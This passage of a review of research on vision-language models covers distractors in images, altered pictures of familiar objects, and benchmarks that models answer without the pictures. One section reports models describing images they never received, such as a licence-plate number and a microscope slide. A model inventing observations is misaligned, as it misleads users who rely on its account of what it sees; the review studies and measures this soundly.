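The researchers conclude that the medium matters more than the content, because handwritten formulas in the picture had much the same effect as extra figures. But those formulas were unrelated to the problem, while Sonnet wrote the typed sentences to fit it. In a triangle problem, a fact about that triangle is more worth considering than an unrelated formula. Handwriting Sonnet's sentences in the picture would test the effect of the medium alone.

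It is also unclear whether long reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is unsure. Prompting models to use up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens made their reasoning much longer than it was without a stated limit, but hardly changed their accuracy. However, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate with its high thinking budget than with its low one.

What the reasoning mentions predicts errors better than its length does. For each answer, Bae and colleagues had a language model list the features mentioned and calculated

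distractor share = features of the distractors / all features mentioned.

If the reasoning mentions a tail, a flat body and a tyre, one third of the features it mentions belong to the distracting object, a vehicle. With conflicting objects, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right more than 97% of the time when this share was below 20%, and almost never when it was above 50%. Part of this pattern comes from how the share is measured, because class names count as features and a model that decides on "vehicle" will probably write the word.

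A second experiment gives better evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers kept the finished reasoning but blocked attention from the final answer to the words about distractors, which raised accuracy. Blocking attention to the words about the main object lowered accuracy.

Idis cannot show whether reasoning helps, because none of the models in its main experiments was an ordinary model without reasoning training.

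### True notes that lead to wrong answers

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with Distract-Bench. They are a different team from the one that compared typed MMLU questions with pictures of them. They started with 800 questions from MMMU and two visual mathematics tests, MathVision and MathVista. People designed 100 example distractors, and GPT-5.5 followed these examples to write editing instructions for the remaining pictures. OpenAI's GPT-Image2 then drew the additions.

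Each addition had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the answer. Human experts checked every picture and kept 506. One picture shows three waves, and the question is which has the highest amplitude. The answer is A, but a note on C correctly marks it as the wave with the highest frequency. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and several of its reasoning versions chose C.

Many of these additions are misleading, not just irrelevant. The prompt instructs GPT-5.5 to name a specific wrong answer that the addition should encourage, and recommends bright red. In one of the prompt's examples, a red oval labeled "Five Cats" surrounds a wrong option showing five cats. This is a pre-marked option much like Lim and Lee's.

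The human check also missed at least one serious error. One question asks whether a function, drawn as a horizontal line, is even, meaning that *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*) throughout its domain. The original answer is yes, but the added note, "*x* ≥ 0 only", removes the negative half of the domain and makes the answer no. All six reasoning models and the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered no, and the benchmark would count them all as wrong. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the original answer.

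The table gives accuracy in per cent and the reported drop in points.

| Model | Without distractor | With distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
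| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

With the distractors, all six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base model. This did not happen when the researchers damaged the same 506 pictures with effects such as blur, noise and fog. In normalized accuracy (the new accuracy divided by the old), the reasoning versions averaged 1.3 points higher than their base models with damaged pictures, but 5.0 points lower with the distractors. A less clear picture therefore can't explain the reasoning versions' extra losses.

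MMR1 lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but was still slightly more accurate with the distractors present, so a larger drop doesn't always mean a worse model. GPT-5, a reasoning model, lost less than GPT-4o, but the two differ in much more than reasoning.

### How well the models were matched

Each pair of models in Distract-Bench shares an architecture, and all the models received the same open-ended prompt, which let the base models write out their reasoning too. The comparison therefore measures the effect of additional training, not the effect of reasoning versus answering immediately.

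Separate teams made the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with their own questions and methods, so the additional training differed in more than reasoning. Any further training on clean pictures might make a model more likely to treat everything in a picture as relevant. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a team could train two copies of the base model on the same questions, one with written reasoning and one with answers only.

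Differences in accuracy explain some of the gap. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 were less accurate than their base model even without distractors, and less accurate models tend to change more of their right answers. But MMR1, MM-Eureka and OpenVLThinker started out more accurate than the base model and still lost more.

The sample of 506 questions is small for such comparisons, and Sun and colleagues give no confidence intervals. MMR1's drop is larger than the base model's by 1.8 points, or about nine questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's is larger by about 14 questions. Five of the six comparisons use the same base model, so an unusually lucky result for that model would affect all five.

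The output limit could also matter. The researchers allowed 4,096 tokens by default and 16,384 for MathVision and MathVista, but didn't say which limit applied to Distract-Bench. If it was the lower one, some long responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

The questions that passed the checks are also unusually easy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80% on them without distractors, compared with 25% on MathVision, 53% on MMMU and about 70% on MathVista.

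Longer explanations offer more chances to mention a distractor, so mentions alone are weak evidence of harm. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned the distractor in 37.5% of its answers, about twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its score fell by only 1.2 points. Wrong answers did mention the distractor more often than right ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 33.8% and 13.7%, so most of its wrong answers still did not mention it.

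Differences in the type of distraction probably explain much of the disagreement with I-ScienceQA. MM-Eureka lost slightly less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B to unrelated pictures and hints, but 3.4 points more to the notes in Distract-Bench. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, R1-OneVision showed a similar contrast between unrelated photographs and false descriptions. A model can use a true statement about the diagram as a step in a wrong argument, but it has little to reason about in an unrelated landscape.

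### Prompts and other remedies

Telling models to ignore distractions had mixed effects in I-ScienceQA. With added images, the instruction raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the images had not lowered that model's accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. In the same condition, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.4%, and the 19-billion-parameter CogVLM2 did worse with the instruction in all four conditions.

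Liu and colleagues also gave LLaVA-7B an image encoder trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to a picture. They found almost no benefit to its accuracy with distractions. With the new encoder, the model's accuracy fell 3.8 points instead of 4.6 on inserted images, but it fell slightly more than before on added hints.

Fine-tuning on distracted questions produced larger gains. On a held-out part of I-ScienceQA, accuracy with added images rose from 51.5% to 64.6% for LLaVA-7B and from 81.4% to 86.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Much of this is probably ordinary learning of ScienceQA, because added images had not lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy in the main test and had lowered LLaVA-7B's by only 3.3 points. The AAAI paper does not report accuracy on undistracted questions after fine-tuning, which would settle whether this explanation is right.

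In a prompt written for Idis, Bae and colleagues told the model to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's features. The prompt raised accuracy on the photographs by 0.5 to 1.2 points. They also warned the model that the most prominent object may not be the main one, so the prompt may have helped by clarifying the question.

They tried a similar prompt on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds in which the background sometimes suggests the wrong type. The gains of 1.8 to 4.0 points reported in the text apply only to pictures with a conflicting background, according to the detailed results. Overall accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points. When the background matched the bird, two of the four models did worse with the prompt, by 0.8 and 1.5 points, presumably because they made less use of the helpful background.

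## Altered pictures of familiar things

A model asked how many legs a photographed puma has can count them, or it can recognise the puma and recall that pumas have four. Both methods give the same answer on an ordinary photograph, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Altered-picture tests distinguish between them by changing the familiar object, for instance by adding a fifth leg, so that the remembered answer is wrong.

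The remembered answer differs slightly from a language prior because it can depend on the image. If the question mentions only "this animal", the model has to recognise the puma in the picture before it can use what it learned about pumas.

### A puma with five legs

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, along with optical illusions and grids of shapes in which one cell breaks the pattern. For one animal picture, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw a puma from the side and then add a fifth leg, and they kept only versions in which the extra leg was clear. They asked "How many legs does this animal have?", "Count the legs of this animal" and "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The correct answers are five, five and no, but a model relying on memory would answer four, four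 and yes.

The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five identified the unaltered subjects and gave their usual counts without a mistake. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the counting questions and 25.11% on the yes-or-no identification question. Of the replies to the counting questions, 75.70% gave the usual count. On the altered animals, accuracy was 2.12%, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

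A model that guessed without seeing the legs would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so 25.11% shows a bias towards the wrong answer. The wording may exaggerate this bias a little, because a puma is a four-legged kind of animal even if the one pictured has a different number of legs. The 17.05% average also includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them about unaltered illusions. Without the illusion questions, the average is 11.4%.

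### Removing the surroundings

Vo and colleagues then removed the background from the pictures and asked the counting questions again. They kept only the subject of each photograph, and in drawn pictures, such as flags, they deleted or redesigned everything except the subject. The table shows the percentages of right and remembered answers before and after the background was removed.

| Model | Right answer | Remembered answer |
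|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 → 40.7 | 76.8 → 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6 → 42.5 | 76.6 → 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 → 39.7 | 76.6 → 32.7 |
| o3 | 18.5 → 35.3 | 74.8 → 34.6 |
| o4-mini | 20.3 → 32.5 | 73.7 → 28.5 |

Removing the background raised accuracy by an average of 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The stripes or legs to be counted were still there, so the change should not have helped a model that could not make them out. The shoe around a logo, or the savannah around an animal, helps a model recognise the subject, and recognition seems to prompt the remembered answer. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by an average of 4.49 points.

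Removing the surroundings solved only part of the problem. Remembered answers fell by 40.58 points, about twice the gain in accuracy, so other wrong answers replaced roughly half of the remembered answers that disappeared. For o4-mini, remembered answers fell by 45 points while accuracy rose by only 12. Without the surroundings to prompt a remembered answer, these models often miscounted.

Some of the gain may also come from easier counting. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the background by cropping pictures of animals to the lower half, which hides the head and leaves less around the legs. Pasting the altered subject into an unrelated scene of similar complexity would show how much of the gain depends on recognition.

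A related experiment tested whether the image encoder detects the extra leg. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in a small LLaVA-OneVision model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71% because it nearly always answered four. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected. But Gemini had edited the five-legged pictures to add the leg, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing. Plain rectangles avoid that problem, and on those pictures the classifier scored 99.42% and the complete model 65.52%. Pictures of rectangles have no usual number to memorize, so this model was evidently also bad at counting.

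### The same question under two instructions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds the tower. The right answer is the desert under the first instruction and the city under the second. A model passes an item only if it prefers the right answer both times.

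The benchmark has 3,049 items, all checked by people, with five kinds of conflict: place and time, colour, count, size, and weight. About half concern place and time, and only 67 concern weight. The main score compares the probabilities the model gives the two candidate answers, so it does not depend on how the model phrases its reply.

Six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families preferred the picture's answer on 45.7% of the items when told to use the picture, and the remembered answer on 68.9% when told to ignore it. They did both on only 14.7%. They therefore preferred the picture's answer under both instructions on 31.0% of the items (45.7 − 14.7) and the remembered answer under both on 54.2% (68.9 − 14.7). The same calculation works for a second version of the test, which replaces the picture with a sentence stating the altered fact.

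| Evidence | Followed both instructions | Evidence's answer both times | Remembered answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 14.7% | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| Sentence | 43.4% | 30.5% | 26.1% |

If a model answers "desert" when told to use the picture and "city" when told to ignore it, it has both recognized what the picture shows and recalled the fact. If it answers "desert" both times, it has recognized what the picture shows but failed to ignore it. A test with only the first instruction would count that as a complete success. These two patterns account for 45.7% of the items. An inability to see the picture cannot explain any failures on these items, except where the model happened to favor the pictured answer regardless of the picture.

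The remaining 54.2% are ambiguous, because a model that answers "city" both times may have missed the desert or disregarded it. The sentences help a little here. A model can hardly fail to see a typed sentence, yet the models still kept to the remembered answer on 26.1% of the items. (The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the picture.)

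Li and colleagues tested whether the altered detail was available in the language model's last layer by redrawing pictures from the visual tokens there. They trained the drawing program only on ordinary photographs, so that it would not learn to add a fifth leg. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn animals and found the altered number in 93.4% to 97.8% of them, although the models scored near zero on the altered pictures.

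The researchers infer that the models have the evidence but fail to use it. This is convincing for colours but less so for counts. A redrawn animal with five legs shows that the model kept the picture, but not that it counted the legs, because the people looking at the drawing did the counting. The results by type are consistent with this reservation. With pictures, the models followed both instructions on 32.8% of the colour items but only 2.8% of the count items. With sentences, which state the number, they did so on 60.4% of the count items.

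A good part of the failure lies in choosing between the picture and memory, since the models improved without being taught to count or recognise colours. After fine-tuning on 1,136 items about place and time, they followed both instructions on 52.7% of the items across all five types. In a lighter method, the researchers gave no instruction and instead set one learned component of the models' internal vectors to one value for "use the picture" and another for "use memory". This raised the score from 14.7% to 37.7%, while using a randomly chosen component lowered it to 5.9%.

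### False text beside an unusual picture

A caption or search result can support the remembered answer too. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) pairs 499 unusual pictures with false sentences describing what people would normally expect. For example, a picture of somebody putting salt in coffee is paired with a sentence describing sugar. Unlike the irrelevant captions in MoGround, these sentences contradict the pictures.

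GPT-5.1 was right 7.9% of the time when it received the picture and the false sentence together, even though the prompt told it to give priority to the picture in a conflict. It was right 84.2% of the time under a procedure with two separate calls to the model:

1. The first call receives the picture and the question, but not the sentence. The model describes what it sees and gives its confidence from 0 to 1.
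2. The second call receives the question, the sentence, the description and the confidence, but not the picture. The prompt tells the model to trust the description if its confidence is above 0.7 and the two conflict, and allows it to rely on the sentence if the confidence is below 0.4 or the description reports that the evidence is not visible.

A control kept both calls but also included the sentence in the first one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

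| Model | Picture alone | With false sentence | Two calls, sentence in both | Two calls, sentence only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

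For GPT-5.1, hiding the sentence from the first call accounts for at most 20.5 of the 76.3 points gained. For Kimi-K2.5, hiding it lowered accuracy. Using the first description as the final answer gave GPT-5.1 only 49.7%, although some descriptions may have lost marks for not answering the question directly. In another two-call version, the second prompt instructed the model only to use its best judgment about any conflict, and accuracy was 11.8%. Accuracy reached 73.5% with a single call in which the model listed the evidence from the picture and the sentence separately before answering. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the instructions about how to settle a conflict.

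The questions are a more serious problem. Many ask what is usual, such as what food is usually heated in a microwave. The benchmark's right answer to that one is ice cream, because that is what the picture shows, but a model that answers "leftovers" has answered the question as written. The successful procedure's second prompt removes the ambiguity by telling the model to answer about the image shown rather than what is typical, so part of the increase to 84.2% must come from clarifying the question.

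This would also explain why five of the six models did better with a false sentence than with the picture alone. The prompt with the false sentence told the models to favour the picture, while the picture-only prompt did not mention conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 8.6% to 52.3%, which is hard to explain if the false sentence were the only change.

In a cleaner comparison, using 499 ordinary photographs where the usual answer is also the visible one, a false sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the source of the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the material for 100 of the unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the false sentence and 85.0% with the two-call procedure. On that set, the other three models tested did better when given everything at once. Lai and Huang describe their benchmark as a stress test and do not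 claim that it measures how often such errors occur in practice.

### Worked examples and newer models

Wang, Wu and colleagues published the newest of these results in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026). They put solved examples in the prompt before asking about leg counts, colours, traffic sign shapes, which way objects face or where they are. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on altered pictures but fell by 1.6 on ordinary ones.

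If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved on both altered and ordinary pictures, at least where ordinary pictures left room for improvement. The researchers conclude that the larger models already had the necessary visual ability. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. Vo and colleagues had found that examples of animals with extra legs did not help o4-mini, which sometimes described the examples as possibly incorrect.

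The two larger models improved at counting by 29.4 and 32.6 points on altered animals but got worse by 6.3 and 7.0 points on ordinary ones. Half of the examples showed altered pictures where possible, so the models may have learned to expect an unusual number of legs as well as to look more carefully.

The examples also helped models from other families. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5% and Gemma-4-31B from 75.2% to 86.6% on altered and ordinary pictures combined. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest evidence is that GPT-6 Luna resisted misleading cues on Rahimiakbar and colleagues' recoloured photographs, but colour is one of the easier attributes, so we can infer little about counting from this result.

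### Rare pictures and sensible guesses

Pictures of five-legged pumas are rare, so a model that sometimes miscounts often does best to rely on memory. Suppose one puma picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the model always counts those correctly but also counts five in 1% of ordinary pictures. In a million pictures, it will count five legs about 10,100 times and be right in only 100 of them, so it should answer "four" even when it counts five. If half the pictures are altered, a count of five is right 99% of the time.

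A model that receives one question at a time cannot know that it is taking a test in which altered pictures are common. On this view, the examples used by Wang and colleagues help because they give the model this information, and we should expect the small loss in accuracy on ordinary animals.

This defence works best when the picture is hard to read. But Vo and colleagues selected pictures of animals whose extra leg was easy to see, and people could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Telling the models to rely only on the details in the image barely helped, although that instruction should have made clear what the user wanted. Some users are also looking for the exceptions, such as someone checking for a counterfeit shoe, who needs to know if it has a fourth stripe.

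*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes industrial and medical pictures, where exceptions matter more. The table gives percentage accuracy on original and altered pictures.

| Model | Existence | Counting | Fashion | Industry | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1 → 57.7 | 93.2 → 15.1 | 67.8 → 44.3 | 72.6 → 85.1 | 60.8 → 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8 → 62.3 | 84.1 → 19.5 | 55.5 → 42.6 | 77.7 → 67.3 | 47.6 → 41.5 |
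| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6 → 31.9 | 88.3 → 14.8 | 67.9 → 32.5 | 93.4 → 51.7 | 57.2 → 27.2 |

Performance again fell most on counting, while GPT-5 did better on the altered industrial pictures than on the originals. The influence of memory on a model's answers in one domain is a poor predictor of its influence in another. Many benchmark questions, such as one about a bar chart of invented sales figures, have no answer that a model could remember, and its score on altered pictures does not predict how it will do on those questions.

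Altered pictures may be rare in use, but they help show whether a model's answer came from the picture or from memory. GPT-5 scored 93.2% on the original counting pictures, but on the altered ones it gave the remembered answer 84.5% of the time. If it treats ordinary pictures the same way, most of its correct answers there also came from memory, and the 93.2% is mainly evidence that it recognises familiar things, not that it can count.

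Testers need to report the two scores separately, because an average depends on the share of pictures that are altered. GPT-5 would score 93.1% on counting if one picture in a thousand were altered, and 54.2% if half were.

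## Benchmark questions answered with the picture removed

Because models scored highly without the pictures, benchmark designers in 2024 removed questions that models could answer that way. But newer models have since correctly answered, without the pictures, nearly half of the questions that one of those filters kept, when each question had four options.

### MMStar

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested 22 text-only language models on six picture benchmarks. Google's GeminiPro scored 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures, compared with 22.1% for random choice. On 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, at least six of eight large models chose the right answer. Some questions contain their own answer, such as one about the shape of "the round dirt circle". Others need only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska.

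The researchers also suspected that some models had seen the test questions in training. The vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without pictures and only 44.8% with them. The text-only model it was built from scored 25.7%, which is 17.9 points below Sphinx-X-MoE's score without pictures. The researchers attribute this difference to test questions in the data used to train the model with pictures. However, the text-only model scored 35.1% when its prompt included two solved examples, which reduce refusals and show the expected answer format. This narrows the difference to 8.5 points, so more than half of the original difference probably had another cause.

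To build a benchmark whose questions require the pictures, the researchers gave 22,401 existing questions to eight text-only models and kept those that at most two of them answered correctly. This left 11,607 questions, from which three people chose 1,500 for MMStar. None of the 22 text-only models tested on MMStar scored above 26.4%, with chance at 24.6%. Eight of the 22 had been used to filter the questions, so their low scores were expected. The other 14 provide better evidence, although they were all smaller.

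The researchers also proposed two measures:

gain = accuracy with pictures − accuracy without pictures,

leakage = accuracy without pictures − accuracy of the original text-only model, or zero if this is negative.

GPT-4V had the highest accuracy on MMStar, 57.1%, and the largest gain from seeing the pictures, 43.6 points. Its accuracy without them was therefore 13.5%, about 11 points below chance, so it must often have declined to answer. If it had guessed at random instead, its gain would have been 32.5 points. A model can increase its gain by declining to answer when the picture is removed, without using pictures any better.

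### MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) revised MMMU in *MMMU-Pro*. They gave the questions without pictures to four open text-only models, ten times each, and removed a question if at least three models each answered it correctly more than five times. One MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks who gave the strongest support to the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. Llama-3-70B chose "Western farmers" from the organisation's name alone. The researchers sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts removed 70 of these that had no clear connection to their pictures.

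The second step raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them twice. In the third step, annotators took a photo or screenshot of each question on a display, so that a model received the words and the figure as one image. The table shows accuracy in per cent after each step.

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Up to ten options | Screenshot |
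|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

The filter lowered these models' scores by only 4 or 5 points, while the extra options lowered them by 9 to 14. Part of the second drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o knew the answer to a share *k* of the four-option questions and guessed the rest, then *k* + 0.249(1 − *k*) = 0.647, and *k* is 53%. With the extra options, the same knowledge should give a score of about 59%. That explains 5.7 of the 10.7 points that GPT-4o lost, and it must have lost the other 5.0 by switching from right answers to the new options.

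The screenshots make the task harder, partly for the reasons that affect any question shown as an image, but a model can still answer from the words alone. For example, it can read "the Grange" in a screenshot and ignore the cartoon. A tester also cannot measure blind accuracy in this condition by withholding the image, because that would remove the question too.

Scores on MMMU-Pro have since risen from about 50% to about 90%. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard, dated 1 September, with 90.64%, and the next seven models were within 2.4 points. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. These scores are above the 85.4% that Yue and colleagues estimated for the best human experts with ten options. They based that estimate on people's results on the original MMMU and did not test anyone on MMMU-Pro.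 Vals AI now labels the benchmark archived.

### Four newer models without pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro, three that cover medicine and microscopy, and two that use videos. Without the pictures or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest on the medical ones.

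The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes a picture it never received. They wrote 200 questions about missing pictures, and on average the models they tested answered more than 60% of them as if they could see a picture. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number on a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The 60% figure may slightly overstate how often models invent pictures, because it counts any reply that neither mentions a missing image nor expresses doubt, even if the reply describes nothing.

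The MMMU-Pro result does not apply directly to the leaderboards. Asadi and colleagues used the version with four options per question, which leaves out the second of the benchmark's three safeguards, while the official score averages results with up to ten options and with screenshots. The result does show that the 2024 filter no longer works well. It removed the questions that most of the text-only models could answer, yet three of the newer models still answered 45% to 50% of the rest correctly without pictures.

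### Subtracting chance from the ratio

The 70% to 80% is a ratio of two accuracies, and both include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with pictures and 60% without. The ratio is 60/80, or 75%. Random guessing would have given it 25% in either condition, so the model is 55 points above chance with pictures and 35 without, and

(60 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 35/55 = 64%.

The correction matters most when questions have few options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing scores about 50%. A model that scores 70% with the scans and guesses at random without them has a ratio of 71% before the correction and zero after it.

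Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered without the image on each of three benchmarks, which is enough to correct nine of the ratios for chance. The table uses a chance level of 24.9% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks, whose questions have five options.

| Benchmark and model | With pictures | Without pictures | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
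| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
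| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The average of these nine ratios falls from 63% to 47%. That is still a lot for questions meant to test vision, but it is well short of the headline figure. (The correction assumes that models guess when they don't know. If a model declined instead, the correction subtracts too much.)

The table also contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy added by the pictures for every model and benchmark. If that were true, every ratio would be above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's is below 50% on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The claim may come from a different run than the counts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

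Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate on all three benchmarks when the pictures were included and the least accurate when they were removed.

### Withholding the picture silently or asking for a guess

Asadi and colleagues withheld the pictures without telling the models. For MMMU-Pro, they still asked for an answer "based on the provided image(s)" and required the model to choose an option. In a second condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

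On all three benchmarks in this comparison, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the silent prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in 5, and the same with both in 2. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers infer that when a model behaves as if a picture were present, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess.

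A simpler explanation is that the model reasons less when told to guess. "Take your best guess" suggests that a quick answer is enough, and asking for a reason also changes the task slightly. Comparing the length of the reasoning in the two conditions would help test this. The researchers tried only one model and one wording of each prompt, so the result may not hold for others.

A filter that prompts models to guess may miss some questions they can answer without the picture. The silent condition can also understate blind accuracy if a model replies that no picture is attached and the test marks this wrong. Counting those replies separately would show how often this happens.

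The silent prompts also named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the name raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training, such as their style or some of their answers. Most users' questions don't name a benchmark, so the blind scores may overstate how well a model would answer similar questions from users.

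### A text-only model and chest X-rays

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 public training questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters and was released before the benchmark. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

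The model must have learned which answers tend to go with which wordings and options, much as a text-only model did on Social IQa. It can't have learned to interpret X-rays, because it never received one.

The comparison with radiologists was uneven because, unlike the model, they hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is strong evidence that many answers in ReXVQA can be guessed from its wording, so a high score after training on it is little evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about models that haven't trained on those questions, because they may not have learned the patterns in the wording.

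### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean an existing benchmark before comparing a particular group of models, which they call B-Clean:

1. Test every model on the whole benchmark with the pictures silently withheld.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove any further questions that it answers correctly.
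4. Test all the models on the remaining questions with the pictures.

They applied this procedure to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
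| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The scores are accuracy in per cent with pictures, before and after cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that blind answers had distorted the original rankings. But chance could easily explain both changes. After cleaning, the two models were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been almost level before.

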